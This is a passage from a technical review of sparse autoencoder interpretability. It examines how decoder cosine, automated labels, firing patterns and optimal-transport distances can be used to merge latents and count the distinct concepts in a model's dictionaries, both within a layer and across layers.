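The opposite error occurs when latents for one concept are too far apart to merge. In *Beyond SAEs*, a dictionary of 3,072 latents for CLIP has one latent for golden retrievers. A dictionary of 12,288 latents, trained by the same method, has six latents with directions similar to that one, which respond to features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Each has a cosine of 0.65 to 0.75 with the golden retriever latent, but only about 0.5 with the other five. For any two of the six, 32% to 50% of the images that activate either one activate both.

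A threshold of 0.7 would count these six latents as six concepts. If "golden retriever" is the right level of detail, that is five too many. The paper describes them as finer concepts, which is also plausible, since a tail and a muzzle are different concepts. Two other types of autoencoder kept almost the same single retriever latent at both widths, with cosines of 0.98 and 0.99. The similarity penalty may also have pushed the six latents further apart.

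These latents fit the same simple model as the pronouns, with $s$ at about 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would merge them, but also any two distinct concepts that share half of their squared length. The pronoun latents, which arguably should stay separate, have a higher cosine than the retriever latents, which arguably should merge, so no single threshold can treat both cases correctly.

Under this model, a latent for retrievers in general, with the direction $g$, would have a cosine of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, with each of the six. Adding this latent to the larger dictionary would lower the single-linkage count at a threshold of 0.7 from six families to one, because it would link all the others together. Complete linkage would pair the general latent with one of the six and still return six families.

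### Weekdays and other circles

These examples all rest on the assumption that a concept corresponds to one direction, perhaps with some copies or fragments. *Beyond SAEs* makes the same assumption but acknowledges that some concepts may instead form curved structures, called manifolds. The best-known example is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao and colleagues, 2024) clustered the latents of dictionaries for GPT-2 small and Mistral-7B. In some clusters, the latents together represented a circle, with the days of the week or the months of the year arranged around it in order.

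Such a cluster can look like a group of near-duplicates. Suppose a dictionary has one latent per weekday, with decoder directions evenly spaced around a circle, and half of each direction's squared length comes from a component common to all seven. The cosine is then 0.81 between neighbouring days, 0.39 between days two apart, and 0.05 between days three apart. At a threshold of 0.7, single linkage links each day to its neighbours and so puts all seven in one family. Complete linkage can join only neighbours, so it returns four families, made up of three pairs and a single day. At a threshold of 0.85, both methods return seven families.

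The correct count is seven if each day is a concept, or one if the concept is the day of the week, a variable with seven values. A count of four does not correspond to anything in the model. Even when a merge rule returns one family, it would be wrong to treat its members as copies and keep only one. In this example, the directions for Monday and Thursday are almost perpendicular, so Monday's latent could not replace Thursday's.

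The number of latents on a circle need not match the number of days either. A wider dictionary could cover the same circle with 20 latents, each responding to a short arc. Neighbouring latents would then have a cosine of 0.98 and count as duplicates even by Mudide and colleagues' criterion, although no two would be the same. In this case, the number of latents depends on the width of the dictionary, and the cosine between neighbours depends on how closely they are packed.

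Counting the axes that a group of latents spans helps to recognise these groups. Seven exact copies lie along one axis, seven unrelated directions span seven, and the weekdays in this example span three, two for the circle and one for the common component. The ratio of latents to axes is therefore 7 for copies, 1 for unrelated directions and 2.3 for the weekdays. The clusters in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* had a median ratio of 1.67, so most were probably not sets of copies. However, the six retriever latents could also span several axes, so a low ratio does not show that a group forms a circle. Researchers can check for a circle by reconstructing activations from the group's latents alone and plotting them, as Engels and colleagues did.

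## Using labels and directions together

A label and a decoder direction both describe the same latent, so each can be used to check the other. The check is useful only if the two are not wrong in the same ways. They agree more often than they would by chance, but not closely enough for one to replace the other.

### How closely labels follow directions

Zhang and Wang measured how closely labels and decoder directions agree in 136 of their dictionaries. They embedded the latents' automated labels, then compared the cosine between label embeddings with the cosine between decoder directions for 95,206 pairs of latents, about 700 per dictionary.

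On average, pairs with more similar directions also had more similar labels. The Spearman rank correlation between the two similarity scores, which measures how closely their rankings of the pairs agree, was 0.42 over all pairs. Within individual dictionaries, the correlation had a median of about 0.43 and was positive in 130 of the 136, so the result does not depend on a few unusual dictionaries.

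Zhang and Wang conclude that decoder cosine is a defensible proxy for similarity of meaning. That is fair for averages, but a merge rule has to decide about individual pairs. They report the mean label similarity in each band of decoder cosine but not the spread around it, and the mean can rise steadily even if the spread is very wide. If decoder cosine and label similarity, suitably rescaled, followed a joint normal distribution with this correlation, they would rank two randomly chosen pairs in the same order about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1% of pairs with the most similar directions, only about a tenth would also be in the top 1% for label similarity.

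The relation may be stronger among near-duplicates, which are the pairs that matter for merging. The correlation is weak evidence about these pairs, because they are rare and most of the sampled pairs probably had low cosines.

Two latents can have similar labels but dissimilar directions, or similar directions but dissimilar labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) produces labels by injecting a latent's decoder direction into a language model, which describes it in words. It labelled two latents "lessons learned" and "lessons", although the cosine between their directions is only 0.09. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a dictionary trained on astronomy abstracts with one trained on computer science abstracts. They found ten pairs of latents with cosines above 0.95 but little apparent overlap in meaning, such as "Substructure in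 dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". These labels may be too specific. The two latents in each pair responded to text in much the same way, and the labelling model was given abstracts from only one field for each latent, so it could have described a general notion of substructure in that field's terms.

The amount of agreement also depends on the labelling method. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested a method for writing more specific labels on 2,000 latents from a Llama Scope dictionary. For latents with distant directions, the average similarity between labels was 0.475 with Neuronpedia's labels and 0.383 with the new ones, although the directions were the same.

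### Matched latents and curated concepts

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger relation when they studied training runs in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained the same kind of dictionary several times from different random starting points, then paired each latent in one run with a latent in another to maximize the average absolute cosine between their decoder directions. This average is their consistency score. For dictionaries of 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, it was 0.82 for the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each token, and 0.47 for the standard design.

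They then sorted the matched pairs from two TopK runs into bands by cosine similarity, sampled 20 pairs from each band, and had GPT-4.1 label the latents and rate how similar each pair's two labels were.

| Decoder cosine | Matched pairs | Mean label similarity (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
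| 0.58 to 1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |

The table covers two runs of one design, so it supports a claim about pairs of latents. Song and colleagues present it as evidence for a broader claim, that dictionaries which agree more across runs also have more similar labels, but it does not compare the labels of consistent and inconsistent designs.

This comparison across runs is also weak support for merging latents within a dictionary. A latent's close match in another run is probably the same latent learned twice, so their labels should be similar. Within one dictionary, a close neighbour is often a special case or a sibling. The top band is too wide to help choose a threshold, because it includes cosines of both 0.6 and 0.99. Lower bands still contain some good matches. In the second-highest band, two latents for the word "yellow" received a 9, and a threshold of 0.7 would not have merged them.

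In the 2025 workshop paper *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues started from a human-compiled list of 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories and a list of 1,683 academic subjects compiled with a language model. For each concept, they retrieved the Gemma Scope latents whose labels had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the concept's name, then grouped these latents by direction into small overlapping neighbourhoods.

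Many neighbourhoods make sense, such as one with three latents for music albums and another with sugar, honey and bee, on the border between food and animals. A search for "fox" kept returning latents about Fox News, whose nearest neighbour by direction was a latent for wolves. Perhaps these latents respond to the word "fox" in general and their labels are too narrow, or perhaps the direction for the channel's name includes part of the direction for the animal. Yan and colleagues set out to test how well cosine tracks meaning, but they report examples without a correlation. Their method would also overstate any agreement, because it leaves out latents with misleading labels.

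### Three joint merge rules

There are three obvious ways to combine the two signals. A strict rule links two latents only if both similarities pass their thresholds, and a lenient rule links them if either does. The third option is to link them if a weighted sum passes a single threshold:

$$s = w\,s_{\text{dir}} + (1-w)\,s_{\text{label}}$$

Here $s_{\text{dir}}$ is the cosine between decoder directions, $s_{\text{label}}$ is the cosine between labels, and $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1.

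An invented example shows how the rules differ. Suppose a dictionary has these six latents:

- A, "references to cats"
- B, "mentions of cats"
- C, "veterinary clinics", a wrong label for a latent that fires on cats
- D, "rising prices"
- E, "falling prices"
- F, "crude oil", whose direction has absorbed part of the direction for rising prices

The correct count is four, since A, B and C all stand for cats. The decoder directions have these cosines:

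| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | | | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| D | | | | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| E | | | | | 0.05 |

The labels have these, with a higher baseline for unrelated pairs:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
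| C | | | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D | | | | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| E | | | | | 0.60 |

With thresholds of 0.7 for directions and 0.8 for labels, and single linkage throughout, the families are as follows.

| Rule | Families | Count | Pairs wrongly merged | Pairs wrongly separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | AB, C, DE, F | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Directions only | ABC, DF, E | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Both must pass | AB, C, D, E, F | 5 | 0 | 2 |
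| Either may pass | ABC, DEF | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Equal-weight sum of at least 0.7 | ABC, D, E, F | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Labels alone give the right count but the wrong families, because a false merge and a missed latent cancel out in the count. The strict rule avoids the false merges but leaves C out of its family, since one bad label is enough to block a merge. The lenient rule puts C back in its family but lets in errors from both labels and directions, and single linkage then joins E to F through D.

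The weighted sum does best here only because the threshold suits these scores. It returns five families at a threshold of 0.75 and three at 0.65. With the threshold at 0.7, giving labels three-quarters of the weight reproduces the errors of labels alone. Weights are also hard to interpret when the two scores have different ranges. Most label cosines in a real dictionary may lie in a narrow band, so directions could dominate a sum with equal weights. Converting each score to its rank among random pairs from the same dictionary would put both on a common scale, but choosing $w$ would still require some pairs for which the right answer is known.

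The strict and lenient rules together give a range for the count. Under single linkage, adding links cannot raise the count, so the strict rule gives at least as many families as either signal alone, and the lenient rule gives at most as many. The true count can still lie outside the range if both signals miss the same duplicates or make the same false matches.

How much a joint rule helps depends on whether the two signals' errors are independent. In the earlier example, one false match per 10,000 unrelated pairs produced about 13,400 false links in a dictionary of 16,384 latents. If both signals had this error rate and their errors were independent, both would wrongly match only one unrelated pair in 100 million, leaving one or two false links. However, the strict rule, which requires both signals to match, misses more true duplicates. If each signal independently detects 80% of them, the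 strict rule finds 64%, and the lenient rule, which accepts a match from either signal, finds 96%.

In practice, errors in labels and directions are unlikely to be independent. Some labelling pipelines show the labelling model the tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes, so two latents with similar directions tend to get similar labels for that reason alone. A rule that combines labels and directions works better when the labels are based only on the text where the latent fires.

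### Latents with opposite meanings

Labels for rising prices and falling prices are a hard case for any rule that uses label embeddings, because they share a topic but have opposite meanings. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) discusses the same problem with "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white". In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about grant funding had a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. The problem may be smaller for labels, because a single word makes up more of a short label than of a long sentence.

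Opposite concepts usually do not have opposite directions, so directions do not reliably solve the problem. In a small test of 20 pairs of opposite concepts, such as happy and sad, the average cosine between their latents was close to that of random pairs. The test used two Gemma Scope dictionaries, for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Reversing a direction does not reliably produce the opposite concept either. When *SAEVerbalizer* reversed the directions labelled "lessons learned" and "lessons", both descriptions became "lesson plan".

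If the directions are unrelated, the strict rule correctly keeps the two latents apart, while the lenient rule merges them. The strict rule wrongly merges them if the directions are close, which can happen when opposites share a large common component. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine similarity between a model's internal vectors for words is a poor guide to whether the words are synonyms or antonyms. In Pythia, a modest difference between synonyms and antonyms at the embedding layer disappeared in later layers. The study compared activations, not decoder directions, but it suggests that a high cosine similarity does not rule out a contrast in meaning. It would be safer to have a language model read the labels of each pair that passes both thresholds and judge whether they mean the same thing, which is practical because few pairs will pass both.

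Some latents do have nearly opposite directions, but for a different reason. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds that latents firing on a large share of tokens tend to come in such pairs, and suggests that each pair represents a single line. In most designs a latent's activation cannot be negative, so it can only push the reconstruction one way along its direction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows mathematically that the best dictionary uses one latent for a variable that is inactive more than half the time and two opposite latents for one that is active more often. The pairs disappear when the design allows negative activations.

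An ordinary cosine threshold counts two latents that point in opposite directions as two concepts. Using the absolute value of the cosine, as Song and colleagues do when they match runs, would merge them into one. Merging is right if the concept is the whole variable rather than one end of it, and the days of the week raise a similar question. To find these pairs, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* multiplies the cosine between two latents' encoder directions by the cosine between their decoder directions. The product is high when both cosines are strongly negative or both are strongly positive, so counting concepts this way also requires checking the signs to tell opposites from copies.

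### Firing patterns as a third signal

Firing patterns can help where labels and directions conflict. For example, latents for rising and falling prices should rarely fire on the same token, while two exact copies always should. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that firing patterns and directions carry much the same information in one setting. Decoder cosines above 0.5 accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly latents fired when they came from two GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents.

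This compares latents across dictionaries, though. Each dictionary has to represent a common concept separately, so the two versions will fire on the same tokens. But within a single dictionary, about a fifth of the aligned pairs in Zhang and Wang's study fire at mostly different positions.

An early method for grouping latents by firing alone comes from O'Neill and colleagues, who looked for families made up of a general "parent" latent and more specific "children". Their dictionaries decompose one embedding per abstract, so a latent fires on a whole abstract and not on a token. The method works as follows:

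1. Keep only the latents whose labels predict their firing well.
2. For each pair, count the abstracts on which both latents fire, and divide by the number on which the first one fires. Discard values below 0.1.
3. Build a maximum spanning tree, which connects the latents through the strongest remaining links without forming any loops.
4. Point each link from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often. A latent with no incoming link is the parent of a family, and following the links from it gives the children.
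5. Remove the parents and repeat, for three rounds in all, then discard families that largely duplicate others.

The division in the second step matters because parents fire much more often than children. If a parent fires on 10,000 abstracts and a child fires on 100 of them, the overlap is 1% of the parent's firings but 100% of the child's.

The median family had five to seven latents, depending on the dictionary. In the astronomy dictionaries, children fired together with their parent roughly 7 to 12 times as often as with one another. The best families have a clear shared meaning, while O'Neill and colleagues describe the low-scoring ones as mostly spurious. They found no meaningful clusters in the decoder matrix, so firing patterns evidently revealed something that directions did not. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) offers some contrary evidence. It grouped latents in a language model's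 dictionary by how often they fire together, and the groups appeared to occupy distinct regions in the space of directions.

The number of these families is not a count of concepts, because a parent and its children are related but distinct, like machine learning and one of its methods. Families can also overlap, and only 23% to 41% of latents belonged to a family that met the quality standard.

Co-activation can also miss real duplicates. If two latents represent one concept in different contexts, they may never fire together, which makes their overlap zero however similar their directions are. Zhang and Wang's latents for "the" and for possessives such as "whose" come close to this. In their sample, one fired 316 times and the other 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. That is 1.9% of the positions where either fires, but 12% of the rarer latent's firings. O'Neill and colleagues'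 threshold would therefore narrowly link the pair, while a 10% threshold on the first measure would not.

Counting firings per document instead of per token would catch more duplicates of this kind, because a long text often contains both contexts. But it would also link more latents that only share a topic, such as those for dogs and vets. Another option is to compare which other latents each one fires alongside. Two duplicates that never fire together could still fire alongside the same other latents, but so could latents for different concepts, such as rising and falling prices.

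## Matching concepts across layers

The merge rules so far apply to a single dictionary, but a suite usually has a dictionary for every layer, and many concepts appear in most of them. Suppose each of the 26 residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B has 10,000 concept families, and every concept appears in 20 layers. Adding up the layers gives 260,000 concepts, while counting each concept once gives 13,000. Which total to use depends on what the count is for, so a better similarity measure would not settle the choice.

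### One concept or twenty

Counting a concept once, even if it appears in many layers, gives the number of things the model represents. A safety auditor who wants to know whether the model represents deception needs only one entry for it. Much of the repetition comes from how developers build suites, since twenty dictionaries can each learn the same vector from the residual stream. If the developers had trained dictionaries on only every second layer, a total that counts each layer's copy separately would be half as large for the same model.

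Counting the same concept twenty times gives the number of separate parts in the model's computation. Latents with the same meaning can have different functions at different depths. One in an early layer may record that the subject of a sentence is plural, while one in a late layer makes the model more likely to output "are". The "plural nouns" label in McCann's corpus covers latents at 18 sites, and merging them all would hide any such differences in function.

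Some evidence from steering fits the second view. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, looked for latents in Gemma 2 9B that make the model answer from a supplied document rather than from what it learned in training. Steering eight latents from several layers at once worked better than steering any one of them. This evidence is weak because the eight latents may represent different concepts, and steering several latents might work better than steering one even if they all represented the same concept.

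A compromise is to count a concept once while layers pass it along, and again whenever a layer computes it afresh. For example, a model might represent Texas in an early layer because the word appears in the text, and in a later layer because it has computed which state Dallas is in. Similarity scores alone cannot show whether a layer passed a concept along or recomputed it, so this count would require experiments on the model.

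Some designs match concepts across layers during training. A crosscoder's latents read from and write to several layers at once, so a single latent can represent a concept that persists across layers. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) keep a separate dictionary for each layer but train its latents to predict those of the next layer. In eight language models, this produced stronger links between adjacent layers than existing designs did. They chose not to make all layers share one dictionary, since that could miss abstractions specific to a layer. They also caution that their measures of correspondence partly overlap with the training objective. A low count of distinct concepts from such dictionaries would also partly reflect that objective.

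### Why decoder directions drift apart

The decoder directions in one dictionary all reconstruct the same activations, but dictionaries from different layers don't, because every layer in between adds its own output. Some of these additions will tend to accompany a particular concept. For example, when the input contains "cat", later layers may add information about pets, and the direction that best reconstructs "cat" may shift slightly with each addition.

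A simple model shows how quickly this can add up. Suppose the direction for a concept at layer $\ell+1$ is

$$d_{\ell+1} = c\,d_\ell + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,u_\ell$$

where all directions have length 1 and $u_\ell$ is perpendicular to everything that came before. The cosine between layers $n$ apart is then $c^n$. If adjacent layers have a cosine of 0.9, this gives 0.59 after five layers, 0.35 after ten and 0.12 after twenty. A threshold of 0.7 would link latents up to three layers apart and miss the rest.

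Single linkage would still join all the latents into one family through the links between neighbours. Such chaining is usually a fault within a dictionary, but it may be desirable across layers if the concept stays the same along the chain. However, *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) linked highly correlated latents across the layers of GPT-2 small and found chains in which the latents become more specialised in later layers. A family built this way could start with a general concept and end with a narrow one.

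Matching is also a problem for dictionaries of MLP outputs, because each MLP adds its own update to the residual stream and does not have to repeat a vector that is already there. Two MLP latents for related concepts may therefore write in quite different directions, even in adjacent layers.

### Links between latents that cosine misses

In September 2026, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, tested whether decoder cosine can recover the causal links between latents in adjacent layers. They used three dictionaries for Pythia-160M: one for the residual stream after layer 7, one for the MLP output of layer 8, and one for the residual stream after layer 8. A link consists of one latent from each, which they call the state, the update and the target. The test has three steps:

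1. Run the model on 20 million tokens and record which latents fire.
2. Score each triple by how much the target's activation, when the state and the update fire together, exceeds what their separate associations with the target predict. Drop triples with too little data.
3. On tokens where the state and the update both fire, remove the update latent's contribution from the MLP output and measure the change in the target.

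The effect counts as strong if the target changes by at least two standard deviations of its own activation. Of 262,735 candidate triples, 38,125 met this criterion. In 88.0% of these, neither the state nor the update had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. With a cosine threshold of 0.4, the figure was still 62.1%.

Among triples whose update and target had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% showed a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all candidates. A rule that selected links by high cosine would therefore select mostly real links, but it would find few of the real links that exist.

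The result was weaker for layers 21 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B, where Droste and colleagues used dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2. They found 12,139 strong effects among the 30,000 highest-ranked triples. A threshold of 0.7 missed 53.6% of these effects, and a threshold of 0.4 missed 18.9%. The two models' figures are not directly comparable because the lower-ranked triples were not tested here.

A threshold of two standard deviations may also be easier to meet than it sounds. A latent that fires on 1% of tokens, always at strength 10, has a standard deviation of about 1 over all tokens. A change of 2, a fifth of its usual strength, would meet the threshold.

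A causal link between two latents does not make them the same concept, which is the main limitation for counting. A latent for Dallas may help activate a latent for Texas, but a merge rule should keep the two apart. The 88.0% is therefore not a rate of missed merges. It is more useful to someone who counts the concept twenty times and wants to know how the twenty parts connect. The study also covers only adjacent layers, so it does not measure how cosine similarity declines with distance between layers.

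### Labels in neighbouring layers

If a concept persists from one layer to the next, its latents should have similar labels in both. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) at EleutherAI tested this on the 16K dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Latents are numbered arbitrarily in each dictionary, so they first paired latents across layers with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity between decoder directions. They then embedded the labels and added up the similarities between the labels of paired latents.

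Labels in neighbouring layers matched better for the residual stream than for MLP outputs, as expected if the residual stream carries concepts forward and each MLP adds something new. The labelling model received only text on which the latents fire, so the agreement is not simply a by-product of pairing latents by direction. Paulo and colleagues concluded that developers with a limited budget should train wider dictionaries on a subset of residual-stream layers. They suggested that developers who want diverse latents train only on MLP outputs, although these latents were slightly harder to interpret.

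The total similarity does not determine how many concepts two layers share, because the algorithm assigns every latent a partner, including latents whose concept does not exist in the other layer. If unrelated labels have a typical cosine of 0.6, an average of 0.8 could mean that all pairs are moderately similar, or that half are identical and half unrelated. In the first case, the share of concepts that carry over depends on the chosen similarity threshold, while in the second it is half.

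Comparing layers can also expose bad labels. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* used this comparison to find labelling errors by GPT-3.5, where a latent's label did not fit those of its neighbours in adjacent layers. A count based on labels alone would have treated these errors as extra concepts.

### Semantic optimal transport

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, avoid decoder directions altogether. They describe each latent by the contexts in which it fires, where a context is one token position in a text. If latent $i$ fires on token $t$ with strength $a_{i,t}$, the weight of that context is

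$$w_{i,t} = \frac{a_{i,t}}{\sum_s a_{i,s}}$$

where the sum runs over the 500 contexts on which the latent fires most strongly. The weights add up to 1, so the latent becomes a distribution over contexts. Doubling all its activations changes nothing, which is useful because typical strengths differ between layers.

To compare latents from layers 5 and 20, one needs to place their contexts in the same space. Every token passes through every layer, so if the layer 5 latent fires on a token, one can look up the model's activation on that token at layer 20. Each context $t$ thus gets a position $z_t$ in the space of layer 20, whichever latent selected it. The distance between the two latents is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other:

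$$D(i,j) = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\,\|z_p - z_q\|_2 \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_q \pi_{pq} = w_{i,p}, \quad \sum_p \pi_{pq} = w_{j,q}$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount of weight moved from context $p$ of the first latent to context $q$ of the second.

Suppose the shared space is a line, with "the cat slept" at position 0 and "a kitten purred" at position 4. The layer 5 latent fires on these contexts with strengths 6 and 2, so its weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The layer 20 latent fires on both with strength 10, so its weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving a weight of 0.25 over a distance of 4, so $D = 1$.

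The two latents need not share any contexts. Suppose a third latent fires on "my cat yawned" at position 1 and "two kittens played" at position 5, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Moving all the layer 5 latent's weight by one step gives $D = 1$ again, although the two latents never fire together and their overlap would be zero under measures based on co-activation.

However, the distance depends only on when latents fire, not on what they output. A latent that detects plural subjects and a later one that promotes plural verbs could fire on the same tokens with the same relative strengths. Their distance would then be zero, and a merge rule would join them despite their different functions. The method is therefore better suited to counting each concept once than to counting parts of the computation.

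### Matching accuracy

Cao and colleagues tested the method on dictionaries they trained on GPT-2's residual stream, and on Gemma Scope dictionaries for the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B. For each of 100 latents in one layer, the method picked the nearest latent in another. The language model gpt-oss-120b captioned both latents from the text they fire on and judged whether the captions were similar. The table shows the percentage of matches it judged similar, averaged over five runs. Decoder distance is the straight-line distance between rescaled decoder directions. Attribution uses gradients to estimate how much one latent contributes to another.

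| Model and site | Layers | Transport | Decoder cosine | Decoder distance | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 13.0 |
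| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 11.6 |

For GPT-2, decoder cosine falls from 66.2% for adjacent layers to 20.0% for layers six apart, and transport falls almost as steeply. With only 100 latents, gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance. For Gemma, transport does far better than decoder cosine, even for adjacent layers. The choice of site may explain much of this difference between the models, since MLP latents are less likely to share directions across layers.

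Matching one layer at a time and chaining the matches did not improve the decoder methods. Between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, chaining lowered the accuracy of decoder cosine from 20.0% to 7.8%, presumably because errors accumulate. Between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma, chained and direct matching were both about 10% accurate.

The low figures for distant layers may reflect missing counterparts rather than failures of the methods. Each latent gets a match whether or not its concept exists in the other layer, so even a perfect method could not score above the share of latents that have a counterpart, which is unknown. The comparison also probably favours transport over the decoder methods, because the judge and transport both use the text on which latents fire.

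Much of the advantage seems to come from the shared space, not the transport calculation. A simpler method places the contexts in the same space but replaces each latent's distribution with its weighted average position. Different latents can have the same average, such as one that fires equally at positions 0 and 4 and one that fires only at 2. But the simpler method still scored 55.2% for layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, close to transport's 58.6%. For layers 12 and 25 it did better, with 39.6% against 33.6%. That gap may be partly noise, since transport scored 37.6% when Cao and colleagues repeated that evaluation with the same settings.

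They compared transport with matching by a language model in a smaller test on a single layer, because prompting a language model with every pair here would be too expensive. The test used latents that fire on the equals sign in sums such as "3+5=". Plotting such a latent's activation for all 100 sums of two digits shows what it responds to. Ten volunteers, who did not know which method had produced each match, rated transport's matches substantially higher than those of the language model and the decoder methods.

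### Grouping the latents in a circuit

The same distance can group latents from many layers at once, which is closer to what counting concepts requires. Cao and colleagues used agglomerative clustering to divide each circuit of 50 or 200 latents into 5 or 20 groups. For this, they joined the model's activations at all layers into one vector for each context, so that distances between all pairs of latents are measured in the same space.

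A language model tested each group by captioning some of its members and then trying to pick out other members from a set that was half outsiders. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 200 circuits.

| Method | Gemma, 50 latents | GPT-2, 50 latents | Gemma, 200 latents | GPT-2, 200 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 60.5 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 73.7 |
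| Decoder cosine | 51.9 | 69.0 | 55.2 | 71.8 |
| Decoder distance | 54.9 | 55.7 | 62.0 | 72.0 |
| Language model | 58.2 | 65.4 | – | – |
| Attribution | 50.3 | 63.9 | 52.7 | 65.4 |

The language model has no result for the larger circuits because they did not fit into its context window. Transport did best in three of the four settings and tied with decoder cosine in the other. But 60.5% is not far above guessing, so many of the groups probably do not correspond to a single concept that a caption can express. The researchers also fixed the number of groups in advance, so these results do not show how many distinct concepts there are.

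For one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin", people had already grouped the latents by hand on Neuronpedia. The method sorted 50 latents into seven groups that resembled theirs.

### The cost of a full suite

Gemma Scope has 163 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with about 10.5 million latents in total. To avoid comparing every pair, Cao and colleagues first shortlist the 25 latents with the nearest average positions. Matching each latent to all the other dictionaries this way would still take about 42 billion transport calculations. Each requires 250,000 distances between contexts in a space of about 2,304 dimensions, or roughly 1.2 billion arithmetic operations. A GPU that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second would need six days for the total of about $5 \times 10^{19}$. Real code would be slower, and joining the activations of all 26 layers would raise the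 estimate to about 21 weeks.

Using 16 contexts per latent instead of 500 would reduce the number of distances needed for each calculation by a factor of about a thousand. Accuracy for layers 12 and 13 of Gemma was about the same with 16 contexts as with 500 (61.0% and 59.2%), but for layers 12 and 25 it fell from 37.6% with 500 contexts to 29.2% with 16.

Rare latents are a bigger obstacle. The Gemma experiments used 1.28 million tokens and sampled only latents that fired at least 30 times. Collecting 500 contexts for a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would require 50 million tokens. Storing the residual stream at all 26 layers for that many tokens would take about 6 terabytes.

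Even with all the distances, one would still have to group the latents into families. Every latent has a nearest neighbour, so a merge rule needs a threshold, and a distance that is small in a layer with large activations may be large in another. Cao and colleagues prove that a match is reliable if the gap between the distances to the nearest and second-nearest candidates is more than twice the estimation error. This helps with matching but not with duplicates, because if a dictionary contains two copies of a latent, the gap is close to zero and the match looks unreliable, although either copy would be correct.

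No published work appears to report how many concepts remain after merging a whole suite. The closest is McCann's count, which pools latents from many layers of two models, but it covers only 722 latents that researchers had selected for particular behaviours.

A count for one dictionary and the overlap between adjacent layers are not enough to determine how many distinct concepts the whole model has. Suppose again that each of 26 layers has 10,000 concepts, and that 90% of them carry over to the next layer. If the other 1,000 concepts in each later layer have never appeared before, the total is 35,000. If concepts that disappeared in one layer can return in a later one, the total could be as low as 11,000.

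## Whether the count settles as dictionaries change

A merged count describes the model only if the dictionary is missing no concepts and another dictionary trained on the same activations would give the same count. Researchers have tested these conditions by varying the dictionary's width and random seed.

### What a wider dictionary adds

The extra latents in a wider dictionary could represent concepts that a narrower one misses or be finer versions of latents it already has. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* distinguishes these cases with a method called stitching, which inserts a latent from the wide dictionary into the narrow one and measures the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent supplied information that the narrow dictionary lacked. If it rises, the narrow dictionary probably already had that information, and the combined dictionary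 adds it twice.

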